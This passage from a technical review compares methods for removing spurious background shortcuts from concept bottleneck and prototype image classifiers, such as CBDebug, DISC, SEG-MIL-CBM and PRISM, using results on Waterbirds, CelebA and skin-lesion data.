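The repaired Post-hoc model reaches 51.9%, double its original figure. This is still below what ordinary networks reach without any repair, and further below Rubinstein and colleagues' zero-shot result for a large CLIP model. CBDebug retrains only the label predictor of a Post-hoc bottleneck, so the concept scores keep whatever information about the background they had.

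PIP-Net did much better after the repair, perhaps partly because CBDebug retrains the whole PIP-Net network, including the concept extractor. But some of this gain is possible without user feedback. Learning from Failure, an earlier method that uses a network's training behavior to detect probable exceptions to a shortcut, raised PIP-Net's worst-group accuracy to 75.4% on Waterbirds and 56.0% on MetaShift. User feedback added four points on Waterbirds and about one on MetaShift. Feedback also lets an expert keep a concept that an automatic method would suppress, which may matter more in medicine than in bird classification.

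The users did not always agree about which concepts were spurious. Pairs of users who marked the same PIP-Net model, whose concepts are image patches, agreed 98% of the time on Waterbirds and 82% on MetaShift. For the Post-hoc models, whose concepts have names, the figures were 51% and 45%. Names may be harder to judge because a word such as "matted" or "grid" could describe feathers, fur or a fence, while a patch shows what the model responds to.

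The concept list also has to include non-spurious concepts that distinguish the classes. Enouen and Galhotra started from a general list of textures, scenes and objects, which Choi and colleagues had used in earlier work on adapting bottlenecks to changed conditions. They found that none of its concepts separated waterbirds from landbirds well. A user who deleted everything spurious would have had almost nothing left, so Enouen and Galhotra added the CUB bird attributes to the list. For a task with no ready-made set of defining concepts, someone would have to create one first.

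### A language model in place of the user

Enouen and Galhotra also used the language model GPT-3.5 to mark spurious concepts in the Post-hoc bottleneck. Their prompt defined a spurious concept as one that isn't a physical attribute of the object and may correlate with the label only because of bias in the data. This saved enough effort for them to add two more datasets, CelebA and ISIC (photographs of skin lesions).

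| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | MetaShift, worst group | CelebA, worst group | ISIC, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.8% | 84.5% | 8.7% | 39.3 |
| Deletion | 2.5% | 79.6% | 6.5% | 41.7 |
| Deletion and ordinary retraining | 38.0% | 83.0% | 22.2% | 37.7 |
| Reweighting without added pictures | 61.9% | 84.1% | 53.3% | 52.6 |
| Added pictures without reweighting | 32.9% | 84.4% | 38.9% | 18.6 |
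| CBDebug | 58.3% | 87.5% | 51.3% | 58.0 |

GPT-3.5's choices led to about the same accuracy as the students' on the two datasets where both were used. GPT-3.5 deleted more concepts than the students did, which may be why deletion alone was even more harmful, with only 2.5% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group. On CelebA, deletion lowered average accuracy from 76.2% to 19.9%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing between two classes.

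CBDebug's gain on CelebA was the largest of all, from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell to 68.7%. The original model had used "male face" as evidence for dark hair and "female face" for blond hair. The repaired model used "dark color" instead, but its other leading concepts for dark hair were "granite", "mirror", "eyebrow" and "house", which an expert would hardly call the right reasons.

The skin-lesion task is to tell malignant lesions from benign ones, and the spurious features include rulers, hair, ink marks and gel bubbles. AUROC is the probability, here in per cent, that the model gives a randomly chosen malignant lesion a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, so guessing gives 50. The original model scored 39.3, which is worse than guessing, as one would expect if it had learned a correlation that is reversed in the test images. CBDebug scored 58.0, only a little better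 than guessing, and its score varied by almost 12 points between runs. The repair removed much of the harm but did not produce a model that a dermatologist could use.

### Marking image patches instead of words

Unlike the Post-hoc bottleneck, prototype networks such as PIP-Net don't require anyone to think of the spurious concept in advance. PIP-Net learns a set of recurring image patches, called prototypes, from the training images and their class labels. A sparse linear layer adds up the evidence from the prototypes found in a new image. A person can look at the patches behind each prototype and set that prototype's weight to zero if they show something irrelevant.

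Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023) applied PIP-Net to X-rays and skin lesions in *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*. In their skin-lesion data, half of the benign images contain a coloured calibration patch and none of the malignant ones do. A model could learn to treat the patch as evidence that a lesion is harmless, which would be dangerous if a clinic used the patches for all patients. They report that people can correct the model's reasoning by directly disabling the unwanted prototypes.

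The prototypes also revealed mistakes in the data. One prototype for ankle fractures showed casts and splints. These came from follow-up X-rays that the hospital had meant to exclude, since a cast shows that doctors have already found the fracture. Nauta and colleagues suggest removing such images before training so that the model cannot learn the shortcut.

Their PIP-Net used 119 prototypes for skin lesions, about 14 of them for a typical image. That is a lot for a doctor to check, but far fewer than the features in an ordinary network. The approach also depends on PIP-Net learning the task. When *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) tested PIP-Net on chest X-rays with 14 labels, PIP-Net gave meaningful predictions for only two of them.

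A disabled prototype can come back if someone trains the model further. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, addressed this with ProtoPDebug, a method for ProtoPNet, an older prototype network. When a user marks a prototype as spurious, ProtoPDebug cuts out the image region that activates it and stores the region in a list of forbidden examples. Retraining then adds a penalty to the loss:

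forgetting loss = average over classes of the highest activation of any of the class's prototypes on any forbidden region.

A second term favors prototypes that respond to regions the user has marked as good. The user then inspects the new prototypes, and the process repeats until none looks spurious.

A controlled test added coloured squares to the training photographs of three out of five bird species. With one marked example of each square, ProtoPDebug became as accurate on clean test photographs as a model trained without any squares. An older method that needs a mask of the relevant pixels did not reach that accuracy, even with masks for every training image. Each mask guides the model on only one image, whereas ProtoPDebug forbids a marked square in every image.

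Correcting natural shortcuts took several rounds of feedback, because removing one sometimes exposed another. For one species, the model first relied on tree branches, then on a chain after the correction. After two rounds, the user accepted all the prototypes. The average F₁ score over five species rose from 0.56 to 0.62.

Bontempelli and colleagues raised F₁ from 0.26 to 0.54 on chest X-rays for COVID-19, with test images from different sources than the training images. The improvement is large, but the final score is still not good. About a third of the test scans were positive, so if 0.54 is the ordinary F₁ for positive scans, a model that labeled every scan positive would score 0.51.

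In Enouen and Galhotra's comparison, ProtoPDebug left PIP-Net's worst-group accuracy practically unchanged, at 71.6% on Waterbirds and 52.4% on MetaShift. They had adapted it to a network it was not designed for, so this is weak evidence against the method. A plausible reason it did worse than CBDebug is that its forgetting loss only penalizes the use of specified features, so the model can still lower its training loss by using any other feature that correlates with the background. CBDebug changes the training images and their weights, which makes such features less useful.

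### Finding and breaking the correlation during training

In *Discover and Cure*, Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) had already changed the training data in a similar way, but without a user. Their method, DISC, works on an ordinary network and uses 224 concepts, each represented by 200 pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion. CBDebug later reused the concepts and the idea of blending their pictures into the training data.

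DISC assumes that a spurious concept is useful in some parts of the data and not in others. A bed helps to recognise cats photographed indoors but not cats photographed outdoors, while the shape of a cat helps in both cases. DISC first divides the images of each class into clusters, using the features and predictions of a normally trained network. For each cluster j, it calculates Mⱼ, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights of the network's last layer. The product vᵢ · Mⱼ, where vᵢ is the direction of concept i in the network's feature space, measures how much cluster j favours the concept as evidence for a class. The concept's sensitivity is the variance of this product across the clusters:

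Sᵢ = Varⱼ(vᵢ · Mⱼ),

taken for the class with which the concept is most strongly associated. If "bed" has a high sensitivity for cats, DISC blends pictures of beds into the images of dogs. It recalculates the sensitivities in every pass through the data, because suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | MetaShift, worst group | ISIC, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
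| ERM | 63.7% | 62.1% | 36.4 |
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 66.0% | 36.4 |
| DISC | 88.7% | 73.5% | 55.1 |

DISC had the best results of the 13 methods compared on MetaShift and ISIC. Its Waterbirds result is partly due to the extra weight Wu and colleagues gave to minority groups, a step that requires group labels. The weighting alone raised worst-group accuracy to 76.2%, so DISC itself probably added closer to 12 points than 25.

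DISC does not need the exact name of the spurious feature. Without "bamboo" and "forest" in its list, it picked "canopy", "ground" and "plant", and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell by only 0.9 points. On the skin lesions, it used "stripes" in place of rulers. The overlap between concepts that lets a deleted shortcut return as "beach" or "water" helps the repair here, because a picture of a forest canopy breaks the correlation with bamboo almost as well as a picture of bamboo does.

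DISC can't separate a spurious concept from a defining one if the two always occur together. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that if every cat in the training data were on a bed, nothing in the data would show that the bed is irrelevant. A person would know this at once, which is the main argument for having someone mark the concepts. DISC's list of sensitive concepts describes what went wrong in training, but the repaired model is still an ordinary network that computes its labels from unnamed features.

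## Can the shortcut be removed before the concepts are scored?

A repair can weaken a shortcut before the model scores any concepts, but it works best when the spurious feature, such as a lake, occupies its own part of the image. One approach cuts the image into regions and scores each separately. Others neutralise the background or change CLIP's vectors. The largest gains come from tests of CLIP without a concept bottleneck, so it is uncertain how much a concept bottleneck model would benefit.

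### Scoring each region separately

Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, introduced SEG-MIL-CBM, a bottleneck that builds its label score from separate regions of the image:

1. CLIP compares the whole image with a list of concepts and keeps the 32 best matches for Waterbirds.
2. Grounding DINO draws boxes around the places where it finds these concepts, and SAM cuts out what is inside each box. A program merges regions that largely overlap and discards any that cover more than half of the image.
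3. An image network encodes each region with the rest of the picture masked out. A linear layer turns the result into concept scores.
4. A small attention network gives each region a weight for each class. The weights for a class add up to one.
5. The label predictor computes a class score for each region, and the model adds these up using the attention weights.

The score of class y is therefore

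score(y) = Σᵢ α(i, y) × (w(y) · zᵢ + b(y)),

where zᵢ holds the concept scores of region i, w(y) and b(y) are the label predictor's weights and constant for the class, and α(i, y) is the attention weight. If u(i, y) is the attention network's raw output, then

α(i, y) = exp(u(i, y)) / Σⱼ exp(u(j, y)).

Some versions also adjust each term for the size of the region.

For example, suppose SAM cuts a photograph of an albatross in a bamboo forest into two regions, the bird and the bamboo. The waterbird class has a weight of 2 on "webbed feet", a weight of 1 on "hooked beak" and a constant of −1, and a positive total means "waterbird" (the numbers are invented). The bird scores 0.9 and 0.8 on the two concepts, which gives 1.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 1.6. The bamboo scores 0.1 on both, which gives −0.7. With raw attention outputs of 2.2 and 0, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and the total is

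0.9 × 1.6 + 0.1 × (−0.7) = 1.37.

The model predicts "waterbird", and a person can see that the bird contributed 1.44 and the bamboo −0.07. If the attention weights were swapped, the total would be −0.47 and the model would predict "landbird" from the same concept scores.

### Results on birds and dogs

The strongest earlier bottleneck in the paper's comparison is SALF-CBM, which is designed to show where each concept appears in an image (Benou and Riklin Raviv, 2025, *Show and Tell*). The method draws a red circle at each of 49 positions in a training image, one at a time, to focus CLIP on the circled area, and records CLIP's concept scores each time. The scores form a map for each concept, and a layer on top of an image network learns to reproduce these maps. A person can then change a concept's score in one part of an image without changing it elsewhere. In one example, the model mistook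 a traffic light for a parking meter, and raising the scores for "a flashing light" and "the ability to change color" around the traffic light corrected the error.

SALF-CBM condenses each map into a single score before it predicts the label, so the label predictor has no information about where the evidence was. Eisenberg and colleagues tested their own version of SALF-CBM because the full training code was not public.

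They also built Pawrious, a dataset of generated pictures of dogs. The task is to tell companion dogs from working dogs. In the training set, 90% of the companion dogs are in snow and 90% of the working dogs are in a jungle.

| Model | Waterbirds, worst group | Pawrious, worst group | Pawrious, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 60.0% | 75.6% | 98.6% |
| Group DRO | 86.0% | 86.7% | 90.8% |
| Label-free bottleneck | 54.6% | 46.7% | 94.7% |
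| Post-hoc bottleneck | 57.9% | 19.3% | 91.2% |
| SALF-CBM | 65.1% | – | – |
| SEG-MIL-CBM | 72.0% | 87.4% | 97.7% |

On Pawrious, the two whole-image bottlenecks did much worse than ERM on the worst group, while SEG-MIL-CBM matched Group DRO without using group labels in its training loss, though it did use them on the validation images. On Waterbirds, SEG-MIL-CBM beat the other bottlenecks in the table but scored 14 points below Group DRO. The table leaves out the bottleneck that Kim and colleagues trained on LLaVA's concept labels, which had reached 83.2% in their own tests a year earlier.

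### Where the gain comes from

Eisenberg and colleagues tested the model on Waterbirds, removing one component at a time. The full model's score differs slightly from the one in the table above because these tests used a different image network.

| Version of SEG-MIL-CBM | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full model | 71.3% |
| Attention computed from the concept scores | 72.2% |
| No concept-alignment loss | 72.0% |
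| Equal weights for all regions | 66.5% |
| Whole image as the only region | 68.7% |

The concept-alignment loss trains the model to give each region concept scores similar to CLIP's scores for that region. Without it, nothing ties the score called "webbed feet" to webbed feet, or any other score in the bottleneck to its named concept. Removing the loss did not lower worst-group accuracy, so the concepts do not seem to be the source of the robustness.

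Using the regions instead of the whole image added only 2.6 points, and individual runs varied by about one point. Cutting up the image without learned attention gave worse results than leaving it whole. The whole-image version already did better than SALF-CBM's 65.1%, so much of SEG-MIL-CBM's lead must come from something other than the regions. It may come from the image network, which Eisenberg and colleagues fine-tuned on the bird labels, whereas their version of SALF-CBM used a frozen one. They did not repeat the comparison on Pawrious, where the regions may have mattered more.

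The researchers also tested how much the trained model still depends on the background. They split each of 1,000 test images into two pictures, one with the regions combined and one with everything outside them, and ran the model on both.

| Input | Two groups with matching backgrounds | Two groups with mismatched backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Separate regions, as usual | 97.6% and 98.2% | 70.5% and 77.0% |
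| Regions merged into one picture | 88.7% and 89.3% | 78.1% and 84.1% |
| Everything outside the regions | 90.6% and 97.3% | 30.3% and 34.5% |

When the model was given only the parts of the image outside the regions, its predictions mostly followed the scenery, so its image network had learned the shortcut. Even with the regions as input, accuracy was more than 20 points higher on matching backgrounds, so some regions probably contain scenery.

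Nothing in the training prevents the attention network from selecting such a region. It learns from the class labels alone, and in the Waterbirds training set a patch of lake predicts "waterbird" almost as well as the bird does. The background can also influence which regions exist. In the first step, CLIP chooses which concepts to search for based on the whole image, so it might choose webbed feet more often when the image contains water. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the method isn't guaranteed to remove a shortcut, especially if the segmentation misses the object or merges it with the background.

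### Masking the picture or masking the features

SEG-MIL-CBM masks the picture before encoding it. Many other models encode the whole picture and then discard the background features. This is less effective, because the patches in a vision transformer exchange information in every layer. By the last layer, the features of a bird's patches can contain information about a lake behind the bird.

*Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches on Waterbirds using the correct outline of each bird. Masking before encoding gave a worst-group accuracy of 97.2%, while masking the finished features gave 84.0%. The paper's own model, iFAM, finds the outline itself and reached 97.0%. Its first stage divides the image into background and object parts, and its second stage blocks all exchange with background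 patches.

iFAM is not a concept bottleneck, because its parts have no names. Masking also explains little of its accuracy on this dataset. DINOv2, an image network pre-trained without labels, reached up to 95.8% with no mask, compared with 63.7% for the ordinary training that the paper lists. Choosing a better encoder therefore mattered far more than masking.

SALF-CBM's red circles leave the background in the picture, so CLIP can still use it. *Discovering Fine-Grained Visual-Concept Relations by Disentangled Optimal Transport Concept Bottleneck Models* (Xie, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduces DOT-CBM, which matches each concept with individual patches and penalises matches with the background. But its patch features come from an encoder that has processed the whole image. It also uses each patch's similarity to the whole-image vector to estimate which patches are foreground. If that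 vector mostly reflects the lake, the method could treat the lake as foreground.

### Neutralising the background for CLIP

*SegDebias* (Wu and Cai, 2025) corrects CLIP's zero-shot predictions without any training. Grounding DINO and SAM find the bird, and an optimiser then changes the pixels around it until CLIP's similarity scores between the background and the prompts "a photo of a waterbird" and "a photo of a landbird" differ by less than 0.001. This takes under 70 milliseconds on average. CLIP then classifies the original bird on the altered background. The user has to name the object but not the spurious feature.

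With a large CLIP model, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 45.3% to 71.6%. Simply masking the background raised it to only 56.5%, and filling the background with random noise lowered it to 33.9%. An empty or noisy background can evidently still favour one class. This could also affect bottlenecks that score masked regions, because a blank area around a bird may change the concept scores.

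The method was much less useful with smaller CLIP models. With one, worst-group accuracy rose from 25.8% to 36.4%, but average accuracy fell by five points. With another, worst-group accuracy rose from 41.5% to 50.2%, but average accuracy fell by eight points.

### Projecting out a bias

Molahasani, Motamedi and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM*, change CLIP's vectors instead of the picture. They give a language model the class names and ask which features might be spuriously associated with them. The simpler version of the method, PRISM-mini, encodes the answers with CLIP's text encoder, collects the vectors as the columns of a matrix A and removes every direction they span. It does this by multiplying all image and text vectors by

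P = I − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix.

In the earlier two-axis example, the vector for "webbed feet" was (0.8, 0.6). An albatross scored 0.56 in a forest and 0.98 over a lake, and a crow over a lake scored 0.42. If the text vector for "water" is (0, 1), the projection removes the second axis. The albatross then scores 0.56 in both places and the crow scores 0, as they should.

But CLIP's vector for "water" may also point partly along the webbed-feet axis, since its captions often mention ducks and lakes together. If the vector is (0.6, 0.8), the projection removes part of that useful axis too. The albatross in the forest now scores 0.16, the crow −0.12 and the albatross over the lake only 0.04, so water now lowers the score. CLIP's real space has hundreds of dimensions, so removing one direction does less damage than in this example.

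The full version of PRISM learns P. The language model writes scene descriptions that combine each class with each spurious feature, such as a waterbird in a forest. Training adds up two kinds of penalty for pairs of projected descriptions:

- same class, different scene: 1 − similarity
- different class, same scene: max(0, similarity − m)

Training uses no images. The first penalty makes waterbirds in forests more similar to waterbirds on lakes. The second makes waterbirds and landbirds in the same forest less similar, until their similarity falls to the margin m. A margin of 0.6 worked best.

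| Method | Waterbirds, worst group / average | CelebA, worst group / average |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, as tested by Wu and Cai | 45.3% / 84.4% | 72.8% / 87.6% |
| SegDebias | 71.6% / 88.2% | 81.6% / 85.1% |
| CLIP, as tested by Molahasani and colleagues | 36.4% / 89.3% | 72.8% / 87.6% |
| PRISM-mini | 69.5% / 92.6% | 82.6% / 84.4% |
| PRISM | 84.2% / 93.6% | 84.0% / 86.9% |

Both papers used CLIP's ViT-L/14 model, but their starting scores on Waterbirds differ by nine percentage points. Rubinstein and colleagues measured 83.6% for a large CLIP model with no repair, almost as high as PRISM's score after repair. Part of PRISM's gain may therefore depend on a low starting score.

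PRISM's performance also depends heavily on which language model it uses. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 84.0% with GPT-4o but 68.3% with a small DeepSeek model and 58.9% with a Llama model. Unmodified CLIP reached 72.8%, so poor suggestions about bias can reduce worst-group accuracy.

The method assumes that text and images have similar biases. Molahasani and colleagues tested this by having CLIP classify written scene descriptions as if they were pictures. CLIP's accuracy on its worst group was 33.1% for descriptions and 38.3% for images, so the two biases were about equally strong. However, they affected different groups. In the group where CLIP did worst on descriptions, it had classified 87.6% of the images correctly.

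Other work supports the general idea of editing CLIP's vectors. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) split them into 50 learned concepts and removed those related to the background, which improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 22.6%.

### Would these repairs work under a concept bottleneck?

Neither SegDebias nor PRISM has been tested under a concept bottleneck. Both papers compare images directly with class names.

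PRISM removes what CLIP's text encoder associates with words such as "lake", but pictures of lakes may also differ from pictures of forests in other ways. Any faint traces of the background that remain do little harm in zero-shot use, but a bottleneck's label predictor can learn to add them up, so a bottleneck would be a harder test of PRISM.

SegDebias would also need a different target, because two class names give it only one pair of similarities to equalise, while 112 concepts form 6,216 pairs. Even if it equalised every pair, the background could still add the same amount to all 112 scores, and a larger amount for lakes than for forests. The label predictor could then recover the background from the sum of the scores.

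*CHOQOLATE* (Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel, 2026) is the nearest thing to a test. It compares its own CLIP-based bottleneck with two older projection methods, Orth-Proj and Orth-Cali, which remove spurious directions that a person specifies. The paper doesn't explain how it combined the projections with a classifier.

| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired bottleneck | 46.5% | 23.9% |
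| Orth-Proj | 58.8% | 32.0% |
| Orth-Cali | 64.1% | 11.4% |
| Spurious concepts deleted, other weights rescaled | 68.3% | 37.8% |

Of the two projections, Orth-Cali did better on Waterbirds but halved worst-group accuracy on CelebA. Deleting the known spurious concepts after training did at least as well as either projection, although its results varied by 10 to 12 points between runs. The deletion method includes the kind of rescaling that had helped Yuksekgonul and colleagues.

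Making an encoder insensitive to backgrounds can also remove information that some tasks need. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) describes a way to do this to CLIP's image encoder. The encoder's zero-shot accuracy on landbirds rose from 76% to 94%, but its ability to recognise backgrounds collapsed. A bottleneck built on such an encoder could not use habitat as a concept in a task where habitat is relevant.

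### Shortcuts on the object itself

Every method that crops or masks an image relies on the spurious feature being outside the object. In CelebA, SegDebias treats the hair as the object and neutralises the face, which removes many cues to gender. But hair length and style are also cues to gender, and they remain.

In medical images, cropping also fails to remove a shortcut that overlaps the area being examined. Cropping a skin photograph can remove a ruler at the edge but not ink on the lesion. Aniraj and colleagues mention chest tubes, which can bias a model that detects a collapsed lung. If a tube crosses the lung, a crop of the lung will still contain it. In iFAM, a user can exclude a part that repeatedly captures a spurious object, but this removes the tube only if the model has learned it as a separate part.

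Removing the scenery also can't correct an extractor that scores the wings from the head, as in the audit by Saralajew and colleagues. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (2026) therefore assigns each concept to a fixed body part. With part positions marked on well under 1% of the training images, the method reached about three quarters of the localisation accuracy that full annotation gives. It suits pictures of a single object in a standard pose. Ngo and colleagues use separate predictors for cropped parts, which is stricter because a predictor that receives only the wing can't use the head.

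Even a perfect crop doesn't stop CLIP from giving high scores to concepts that aren't visible, because the object itself can suggest them. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) found that concepts which are absent but suggested by the rest of the picture can score about as high as concepts that are present. For example, Kazmierczak and colleagues report that CLIP's score for "tail" rises for pictures that show only a cat's face.

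Traces of the camera and of JPEG compression, which Stojnić and colleagues studied, are even harder to remove because they can be present in every region of a picture, including a crop of the bird.

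## Can a model become more robust and stay interpretable?

A model can become more robust and keep its readable concepts, but black-box methods still do clearly better on Waterbirds, the most widely used test. Readable concept names are also weak evidence that a model is interpretable, since bottlenecks built on meaningless words can classify well.

### Concept models against black boxes

Kim and colleagues' bottleneck, which uses LLaVA's labels, gave the best results for concept models, beating Group DRO on two of three datasets. Black boxes did best on Waterbirds, where they also beat SEG-MIL-CBM, a bottleneck by Eisenberg and colleagues that scores image regions separately. The table includes two black-box methods, JTT and AFR, that need no group labels in training. JTT trains a network twice and gives difficult examples more weight the second time, while AFR adjusts a network after ordinary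 training.

| Test | Model | Worst group / average | Backbone | Group labels in training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift | Bottleneck, LLaVA's labels | 78.0% / 80.0% | ResNet-50 | no | Kim and colleagues, own test |
| MetaShift | DISC | 73.5% / 75.5% | not listed | no | Kim and colleagues, copied |
| MetaShift | Group DRO | 66.0% / 73.6% | not listed | yes | Kim and colleagues, copied |
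| ImageNet-Opener | Bottleneck, LLaVA's labels | 90.0% / 86.1% | ResNet-50 | no | Kim and colleagues, own test |
| ImageNet-Opener | Group DRO | 76.0% / 78.4% | not listed | yes | Kim and colleagues, copied |
| Waterbirds | Bottleneck, LLaVA's labels | 83.2% / 94.2% | ResNet-50 | no | Kim and colleagues, own test |
| Waterbirds | Bottleneck, human labels | 85.0% / 98.4% | ResNet-50 | no | Kim and colleagues, own test |
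| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 91.4% / 93.5% | not listed | yes | Kim and colleagues, copied |
| Waterbirds | SEG-MIL-CBM | 72.0% / 85.7% | ResNet-50 | no | Eisenberg and colleagues, own test |
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 86.0% / 96.0% | not listed | yes | Eisenberg and colleagues, own test |
| Waterbirds | DFR | 92.9% / 94.2% | not listed | small balanced set | Eisenberg and colleagues, copied |
| Waterbirds | AFR | 90.4% / 94.2% | not listed | no | Eisenberg and colleagues, own test |
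| Waterbirds | JTT | 86.7% / 93.6% | not listed | no | Eisenberg and colleagues, own test |
| Pawrious | SEG-MIL-CBM | 87.4% / 97.7% | ResNet-50 | no | Eisenberg and colleagues, own test |
| Pawrious | Group DRO | 86.7% / 90.8% | not listed | yes | Eisenberg and colleagues, own test |
| Pawrious | JTT | 82.3% / 98.5% | not listed | no | Eisenberg and colleagues, own test |

The worst-group figures for Waterbirds are the safest to compare, because the papers share one test set and its groups are large. Group DRO beats the bottleneck with LLaVA's labels by eight points, which is far too much to be chance. Replacing LLaVA's labels with human ones only narrows the gap to six points, so LLaVA's mistakes can't be the main reason for it. Group labels can't explain the whole gap either, since AFR and JTT train without them and still beat both LLaVA's bottleneck and SEG-MIL-CBM.

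The average accuracies for Waterbirds are less comparable because the papers calculate them differently. This accounts for most of the ten or so points that SEG-MIL-CBM seems to lose. In one run of a closely related version, accuracy in the four groups was 96%, 71%, 73% and 98%, and Eisenberg and colleagues list an average of 85%. Weighting the groups by their share of the training set, as Sagawa and colleagues do, would give about 95%.

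On MetaShift, Group DRO has no exceptions in the training set to learn from, but the concept model's lead still seems real. If the test set has equal numbers of cats and dogs, both models recognise 81% to 82% of the cats and the concept model recognises 12 percentage points more of the dogs, so it didn't win just by answering "dog" more often.

The ImageNet-Opener comparison is the weakest. Kim and colleagues copied the Group DRO result from a study of fine-tuning multimodal models, which may have started from a different network. Without Kim and colleagues' correction for wooden tables, their model's lead over Group DRO shrinks from 14 points to four. Their own figures for can openers without cans are all multiples of 2.5%, as they would be with only 40 test images. Their model's 90.0% would then have a standard error of about five points. Group DRO's 76.0% doesn't fit 40 images, so the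 two models may not have been tested on the same images.

On Pawrious, SEG-MIL-CBM also has a much higher average than Group DRO, but a program can fairly easily separate the dog from the generated snow or jungle background.

None of these rows shows that readable concepts themselves make a model less robust, because the black boxes also use different training methods. Researchers could refit a bottleneck's linear label predictor on balanced data, as DFR does with a network's last layer, without making it less readable. The reweighting step of Enouen and Galhotra comes close to this, but it has to estimate the groups from the concept scores.

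### When the weights can't be read

The most robust concept model in the table that works without human concept labels is also hard to read, because its label predictor is a four-layer network. In a linear layer, raising the score for "webbed feet" by one always adds the same amount to the waterbird score. In a network with hidden layers, the effect depends on the other concepts. Suppose one hidden unit computes

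max(0, webbed feet + hooked beak − 1),

where each concept is 0 or 1. Detecting webbed feet then adds 1 if the bird has a hooked beak and nothing if it doesn't. With 428 concepts, nobody could list all such combinations.

A person can still intervene by overwriting a concept and seeing whether the label changes, but can't tell from the weights which concepts to check. Kim and colleagues report no results with a linear label predictor, so it is unclear how much accuracy the model would lose if its weights were readable.

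### Meaningless concepts can classify well

Even a linear label predictor explains little if the concept scores don't mean what their names say. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved that random concepts can support an accurate classifier. Their theorem covers a network with d features and a layer of k "concepts", each a random weighted sum of those features. A linear label predictor on these concepts tries to copy a linear classifier with weights w that uses the features directly. The average squared difference E between their scores satisfies

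E ≤ λ (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² if k < d, and E = 0 if k ≥ d,

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix, which measures how much they vary. In a network with 1,000 features, 100 random concepts lower the bound by only a tenth. A thousand of them can copy any linear classifier exactly.

This includes classifiers that use a shortcut. Take an image vector with one value for webbed feet and one for water, and two nonsense concepts:

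- "blick" = webbed feet + water
- "dorf" = webbed feet − water

With weights of ½ and −½, the label predictor computes ½ × blick − ½ × dorf, which equals water. It now relies entirely on water, although neither concept is named after it. The same could happen if the two concepts were called "hooked beak" and "black wings".

### Limiting how many concepts a decision uses

Srivastava and colleagues propose limiting the number of concepts the label predictor can use. Their number of effective concepts, or NEC, is

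NEC = number of non-zero weights / number of classes.

At an NEC of 5, the label predictor has an average of five non-zero weights per species, or 1,000 across the 200 bird species. The table shows accuracy at this setting, with CLIP features in the first three columns and a network trained on the CUB photographs in the last.

| Concepts | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | CUB | CUB, bird network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
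| Random | 67.6% | 18.0% | 25.4% | 68.9% |
| Label-free bottleneck | 84.1% | 52.9% | 31.4% | 53.5% |
| LaBo | 78.7% | 24.3% | 42.0% | – |
| VLG-CBM | 88.6% | 59.7% | 60.4% | 75.8% |

With CLIP features, random concepts did worse than the three designs in the table, which Srivastava and colleagues take as evidence that the limit controls leakage. The bird network results in the last column don't fit this conclusion, because five random concepts per species reached 68.9% accuracy, 15 points more than the Label-free bottleneck. The network had already learned to separate the species, so even a random mixture of its features is high for some species and low for others.

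NEC counts the concepts used in a prediction but doesn't limit what each one contains. De Santis and colleagues' version of VLG-CBM used phrases such as "bird pizza" as concepts. It would easily stay within a limit on NEC, since it used only one or two of these phrases per prediction.

The limit does make short explanations more complete. Many models have dozens of active concepts, but their explanations show only the five most important. Srivastava and colleagues tested how much this leaves out by deleting all but the five largest weights for each bird species. The prediction changed for 49% of the images with the Label-free bottleneck, 81% with LaBo, and only 0.12% with VLG-CBM. The VLG-CBM result is expected, since that model is already limited to about five weights per class.

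The restricted VLG-CBM was 75.8% accurate on ordinary CUB photographs, compared with 76.7% for the black box. Both were 69.83% accurate on the Waterbirds images, so the readable label predictor did not change accuracy on unfamiliar backgrounds. The comparison does not include worst-group accuracy.

Limiting a model to five active concepts doesn't suit every design. When Eisenberg and colleagues restricted SEG-MIL-CBM to about five on CUB, its accuracy fell almost to chance. They therefore claim that their model can explain single predictions, not that a short list of concepts can summarise the whole task.

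### The linearity problem

In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) describe a similar structural flaw in many CLIP-based bottlenecks, which they call the linearity problem. As in the Post-hoc bottleneck, a linear concept layer W₁ and a linear label predictor W₂ combine into a single linear classifier on the image features, W = W₂W₁. Such a model can bypass its concepts, meaning that changing them hardly affects the classification. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, a model with this structure was more than 85% accurate when its concepts were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law such as "jurisprudentes".

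Tapli and colleagues conclude that the concept layer is mathematically redundant. This is true only if the concept list is long enough and the label predictor can use enough of it. A list of 28 concepts, or a limit of five per class, still restricts which classifiers W can represent. Tapli and colleagues had 2,500 random strings, more than the 2,048 features of their ResNet-50, so we would expect high accuracy from the theorem of Srivastava and colleagues.

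The CBM-Suite framework adds a second layer to the concept extractor, with a ReLU function between the layers that replaces negative values with zero. This prevents the two parts of the model from collapsing into one matrix. With this change, using random words instead of sensible concepts lowered accuracy by about 25 points.

This makes accuracy a better guide to whether the concepts are relevant, but it doesn't stop leakage. The model with sensible concepts was 85.5% accurate, so the one with random words must still have been right about 60% of the time. Guessing among 100 classes would give 1%, so the scores for random words evidently contained a lot of information about the images.

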